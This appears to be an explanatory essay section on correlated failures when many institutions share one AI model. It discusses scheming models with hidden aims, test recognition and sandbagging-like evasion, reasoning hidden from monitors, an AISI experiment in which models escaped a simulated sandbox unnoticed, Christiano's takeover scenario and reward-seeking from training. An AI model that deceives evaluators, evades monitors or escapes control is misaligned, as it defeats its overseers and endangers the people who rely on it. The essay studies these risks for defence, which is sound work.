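Every outage in this section was obvious to the people it affected, unlike the hospitals' postscript fault. The best-documented case of a shared wrong answer comes from American health care and involved a much simpler algorithm than a language model.

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that many US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's treatment costs, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study's records came from one large hospital, but the developer repeated the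 analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias.

Years of use had not revealed this fault in a trusted, widely used product. The algorithm predicted costs well, so a hospital that checked its predictions against actual spending would have found nothing wrong. The researchers discovered the bias because they had both the scores and detailed medical records for the same patients, which few outsiders have.

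No comparable case involving a language model seems to be on the public record. The flattering version of GPT-4o reached all of ChatGPT's users at about the same time, but nobody has documented resulting harm to many institutions at once. Such harm might go unseen for several reasons, so the lack of documented cases doesn't show that it is rare.

No institution sees the others' results. If a fault misdirects ten letters a year at each of a thousand hospitals, it affects 10,000 patients, but each hospital sees only ten mistakes among its 36,500 letters. Toups and colleagues point out that individual decision-makers may not know that everyone is failing the same people, and that none of them is responsible for finding out. Kathleen Creel, who worked on the audit, told Stanford HAI that software providers may not know either.

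Agreement can also make a shared error more convincing. If two hospitals' models both wrongly send a patient to the routine queue, the doctor is likely to take the second answer as confirmation of the first. A shared outage is easier to recognize, because people suspect a common cause when a thousand hospitals lose service on the same morning.

There is no equivalent of Downdetector for wrong answers, since patients in the wrong queue rarely know that a mistake was made. A health ministry could partly make up for this by sending the same few hundred made-up letters to every hospital's system each month and having doctors check the results. That would expose shared mistakes without sharing patients' records, but only for the kinds of letter the ministry thought to include.

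## Failures that are not random: attackers and models with hidden aims

The ministry's made-up letters would test the hospitals' model on the kinds of letter that doctors normally send, but would not show what happens when somebody is trying to make it fail. As with rare software flaws, an attacker doesn't have to wait for ordinary use to produce an input that causes a failure. The attacker only has to work out what such an input looks like, and a long record without failures doesn't show how hard that is.

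A similar problem can arise without an attacker. If training has given a model a hidden aim, the model might behave well in all ordinary conditions and badly in a rare one.

### The argument over Windows

Computer security experts argued about shared flaws and attackers long before language models existed. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, warned that Microsoft's dominance was dangerous because nearly all personal computers had the same vulnerabilities. They cited estimates that Windows had at least 94% of the market.

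They thought two kinds of attack could threaten a whole society. One is an attack on a single indispensable system, such as air traffic control, which a government can pay to guard. The other is a cascade, in which each compromised computer attacks others. Backup machines protect against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that exploits a flaw they share with the main machine.

Geer and colleagues also doubted that repairs could keep up. Microsoft had issued 39 patches by mid-September that year, about one every six days. Many home users did not know how to install them, and organisations with critical systems were afraid to install them without long testing. When the Slammer worm struck, the patch that would have stopped it was already six months old. (Their estimate that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its rivals is much weaker, because they inferred it from the amount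 of code.)

They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry. The trade association that published the report had campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust cases, but said the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

A dominant product is also a more attractive target. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Geer wrote that Microsoft's near-monopoly on desktops drew nearly all attacks to its products. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) cites evidence that attackers use fewer than 6% of published vulnerabilities, and argues that market share helps determine which ones.

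A model becomes a more profitable target as more hospitals share it. Suppose, for example, that finding a way to attack a model costs a criminal £1 million, and each hospital that uses the model is worth £10,000 to the criminal. Attacking a model that 1,000 hospitals share brings in £10 million. If those hospitals are split evenly among twenty unrelated models, each attack brings in only £500,000, which is less than it costs. However, some attacks that work on one AI model also work on others, so the criminal may not need to develop twenty separate attacks.

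### The case for guarding one basket

Replies to Geer and colleagues came almost at once. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) argued that a dominant product also gets more defensive work, and that maintaining several products would strain scarce security staff. Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft compared computers to aircraft. Airlines standardise their fleets because training and maintenance then cost less, even though one design defect could ground every plane.

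*Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) describes a debate between Geer and Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist. Charney argued that two operating systems would not be enough and that the world would need millions, because Slammer had measurably slowed the internet after infecting far less than 1% of the machines on it. This is a good argument about congestion, which can hurt people whose own machines are uninfected. It is weaker for damage to the infected machines, since even two systems could halve the number at risk.

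Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later had doubts about it. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he noted that the Storm worm had reached at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, patches and firewalls. The CrowdStrike failure, though not an attack, also hit less than 1% of Windows machines. This protection is probably smaller for an AI model that one company hosts, because the hospitals' letters all go to the same weights, even though each hospital may add its own instructions and checks.

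Schneier also thought that one system run by experts was safer than two run by people with less expertise, and that variety could add weak points to a network. Variety does add a weak point if one hospital runs two models and either can open the patient register, because an attacker has to defeat only one of them. But if two hospitals each run a different model, neither gains a weak point, and a single attack may not reach both. A country could therefore meet the 50% limit without asking any hospital to maintain two systems.

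Microsoft's later record helped the defenders of monoculture. Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) observed that much of the original argument against monoculture had assumed a company with a culture of insecurity, and that Microsoft had since begun to take security seriously. AI developers have made progress too. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours, but that they still found some way around the rules of every system they tried.

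One compromise is to vary the copies automatically. In March 2006, Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). An attack that relies on the layout of one machine may then fail on the next, while staff still have only one product to maintain. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) called a monoculture with such automated variety a very sensible defence. By 2007, Geer had also granted in ACM Queue that identical and varied computers each had advantages.

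The code-scrambling trick doesn't transfer easily to AI models. A developer can reorder a model's weights without changing any of its answers, but the same inputs will still make it fail. The developer has to change the training to get different failures, and that costs far more than scrambling code.

### A model that waits for a rare condition

Suppose a hospital suspects that the model has a hidden aim, even though nobody is attacking it. Someone may have tampered with its training data, or training may have rewarded the wrong thing. Researchers call a model a schemer if it hides such an aim behind good behaviour.

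Bayes' rule shows how far a clean record should reduce the suspicion. A sound model never misbehaves in this way. A bad one misbehaves with chance q per use, whenever its condition arises. The chance that the bad model gets through n uses without misbehaving is (1 − q)^n, so after n clean uses

odds that the model is bad = starting odds × (1 − q)^n

If the hospital starts with a 5% suspicion, the odds are 1 to 19. The table shows the suspicion that remains after a billion clean uses.

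| Chance of misbehaviour per use | Odds multiplied by | Remaining suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.000045 | About 1 in 420,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.37 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.90 | 4.5% |
| The condition has never occurred | 1 | 5% |

If a model had a billion uses a day, the suspicion in the middle rows would soon become very small. Even if the chance of misbehaving were 1 in 10 billion per use, 100 clean days would reduce the suspicion to about 1 in 420,000. The last row would stay the same. If the model misbehaves only after a certain date, during a war, or when it controls some system that no customer has yet connected to it, uses that don't meet that condition provide no evidence about whether it would misbehave.

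Such a condition would also tend to reach every copy of the model at once. The same cause would then make the hospitals' record useless and make their copies fail together.

In practice a hospital doesn't know q, and a clean record shifts its suspicion towards rarer conditions. Suppose it divides the 5% equally among three possibilities: a condition with a 1 in 100 million chance of occurring in each use, one with a 1 in 10 billion chance, and one that has never occurred. After a billion clean uses, the total falls to 3.2%, and more than half of that is for the condition that has never occurred.

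Unnoticed failures weaken this record too. If people notice only one case in 100, the suspicion in the first row of the table is 4.5% instead of almost zero. A scheming model might try to hide its failures, unlike a model with the postscript fault.

### Tests, real use and monitors

A developer can often simulate a rare condition instead of waiting for it, but a model may recognise the simulation. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Those models are well over a year old. Bronson Schoen, who studies scheming at the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that in programming tasks recent models reason about a grader and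 look for one.

A good test result is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. If a bad model recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in those, 1,000 clean tests provide only about as much evidence as ten it didn't recognise. Recognising a test isn't misconduct, though, and a model that recognises one may behave exactly as it would anyway.

Deployment can reveal what tests miss, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will behave badly with real customers, and some of them may notice. A record of use may be better evidence than any number of tests about conditions that have already arisen, though it is weak evidence about conditions that haven't.

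AI agents now take too many steps for people to read them all, so companies have a second model review the agent's actions and, often, its written reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The report found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

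The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. Written reasoning becomes less useful for monitoring as models can do more without it. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

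In another experiment, researchers told models to get out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, whose developer AISI did not name, did so in 32% of its attempts.

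These figures sound worse than they are. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The 45% also excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so about 16% of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions. The models were also following instructions, so the results don't show how often they would try to escape on their own. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cites recent incidents, including one in the institute's own testing, as evidence that models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend.

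A monitor that misses 45% of attempts is still useful against a model that keeps trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the monitor misses ten out of ten is about 0.03%. The monitor gives much less protection against a model that tries only once, at a time when one success is enough to achieve its aim.

### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how such a moment might arise in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He argued that training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and that a system that seeks influence may score well because systems that do good work are given more to do. From outside, it looks just like a system that does good work without seeking influence.

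At first, some of these systems misbehave clumsily and people correct them. This may leave the systems that misbehave only when they are likely to get away with it. Meanwhile, institutions hand over more of their work. Eventually, society could not recover from many automated systems failing together, which Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure".

He expects the failure to come during another crisis, such as a war or a natural disaster. A few systems go wrong, which worsens the crisis and pushes other systems into conditions far from those they were trained in. Systems that had behaved well to gain influence now have less reason to continue. They do not need to communicate or agree on a plan, because they are all responding to the same change in circumstances.

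If Christiano is right, heavy use provides little reassurance, because models would misbehave only once people could no longer recover. That condition has never occurred, so it belongs in the last row of the table. This also makes the argument hard to test, since we would see a clean record whether he is right or wrong.

The most basic objection is that training may not produce influence-seekers. *Physics of RL*, an essay on training by a researcher who shares some of Christiano's concerns, acknowledges that a model can learn which actions earn high scores without any notion of scores or influence. At the extreme, it could memorise a list of good actions for every task. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2019 that research on employers and their agents gives little reason to expect a more capable agent to leave its employer worse off. However, that research mostly concerns people, who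 rarely all change their behaviour at once.

Another objection is that some less careful systems would misjudge their chances and act too early, which would show investigators what to look for. The unintended actions that Anthropic found in its own records are perhaps a mild example of misconduct found while it was still harmless. How much such discoveries help depends on whether developers change the training that caused the misconduct or only train away the cases they caught.

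Finally, systems from different developers might have conflicting aims. If some would gain by exposing the others, or are honest, a society that used many kinds of model would be harder to deceive than one that relied on a single kind.

### One trusted model or several

Nardo's *The Case for Mixed Deployment* (2025) is based on that possibility. Suppose a company has ten models, any of which might be a schemer. If it runs only the one it trusts most, either all of its copies are scheming or none are. If it runs all ten, some will probably be honest, but the chance that at least one is scheming is higher than if it ran only one.

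Nardo thinks that an honest minority of models could often prevent a disaster. Honest models could point out hidden flaws in another model's code, reveal abilities that others were hiding, or save evidence before anyone deleted it. Even if two models only accused each other, people would know that at least one was untrustworthy. But a single bad model might be enough to leak secrets or spoil a research project.

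In Nardo's worked example, there is a 20% chance that training made every model a schemer and a 20% chance that it made none. In the remaining 60%, the trusted model has a 10% chance of scheming and each of the other nine has a 20% chance, all independently. The chance of catastrophe is the share of schemers raised to the fifth power, so it is only about 3% when half the models scheme. The first row of the table gives Nardo's result for a mixture in which the trusted model does about a fifth of the work. The other rows use the same numbers with different assumptions about the danger.

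| How the danger grows | Chance of catastrophe, trusted model only | Chance of catastrophe, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Steeply, with the fifth power of the share of schemers | 26% | 20% |
| In proportion to the share of schemers | 26% | 31% |
| One schemer is enough | 26% | 73% |

Mixing models helps a little in the first case but does a lot of harm in the last, where each added model is another chance of including a bad one. Even in the first case, almost all of the remaining 20% comes from the possibility that every model is a schemer, and no mixture can reduce that part.

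A commenter on Nardo's essay questioned whether a company that runs half good models and half bad ones is safer than a company with a 50% chance of running only bad ones. If the bad models would escape 30% of the time, the second company's overall risk is 15%, so the mixture is safer only if it more than halves the bad models' chance of escaping. The commenter thought that giving bad models half as many opportunities would probably make little difference, but that having a good model watch a bad one might make a large difference. Nobody had measured whether this would reduce the risk enough.

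Both liked an arrangement that avoids the gamble, in which the most trusted model does the work and models from other companies check it. A bad checker has fewer opportunities to do harm than a bad worker. But the checker may be less capable than the model it checks, and Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges tend to favour models similar to themselves. Two scheming models might also cooperate. For the hospitals, a checker from another company could be worth having even if a second model for sorting the letters was not.

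### Would separate developers produce the same flaw?

The conclusion now depends on the 20% chance that all the models are bad for the same reason. Separate companies might produce the same flaw because they train their models in similar ways. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model many tasks, scores its attempts and strengthens whatever led to high scores. One possible result is a reward-seeker, a model that works out what the grader will reward and does that, whether or not it serves the task's purpose.

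A simple formula from evolutionary biology shows how a habit can spread during training. If attempts that use the habit score better, the odds that the model uses it grow as

odds after t steps = starting odds × e^(s × t)

where s measures the advantage. With an advantage of 0.01 per step, a habit that starts at one attempt in a million reaches half of all attempts after about 1,400 steps. If it starts at one in a thousand, it takes about 700. Two developers whose models start out very differently would then get the same habit, one of them somewhat later. If s is negative, the habit dies out wherever it started.

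Real training is more complicated because the advantage changes as the model learns. Strategies that the model uses more get more practice, so they improve faster. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this a rich-get-richer effect, which means developers who start with different models could get different results. But variety in the tasks may counteract this. A habit that works on only one kind of task gets practice only there, while thinking about the grader can help on all of them. In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, a rarer habit needed more varied tasks to take over, but it still did when there was enough variety. The essay warns against taking the details seriously because the simulations leave out a lot, including any overlap between the skills involved.

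In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which introduces a more general framework for measuring these pressures and finding out why some traits become more common during training. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Every large developer wants a model that can do many kinds of work, so if the prediction holds, they all face this pressure whether or not they share any data.

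The experimental evidence is mixed. Apollo and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, whose developer publishes versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the habit. Still, the result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model a reward-seeker.

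Training can also make copies of one model behave differently. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order and let it choose its own rewards. Some versions claimed to have feelings, some became Party loyalists, and others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. But commercial developers don't let their models choose the rewards, and rewards set by an outside grader pull separate runs towards the same behaviour.

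Even if several companies produced reward-seekers, the models wouldn't share an aim, since each would seek its own grader's approval. One model would have no particular reason to cover for another, which helps if a hospital uses one to check the other. But they might all behave worse when their work is unlikely to be checked. If the hospitals' monitoring systems all went down one Monday, models from five companies could start cutting corners that afternoon without any contact.
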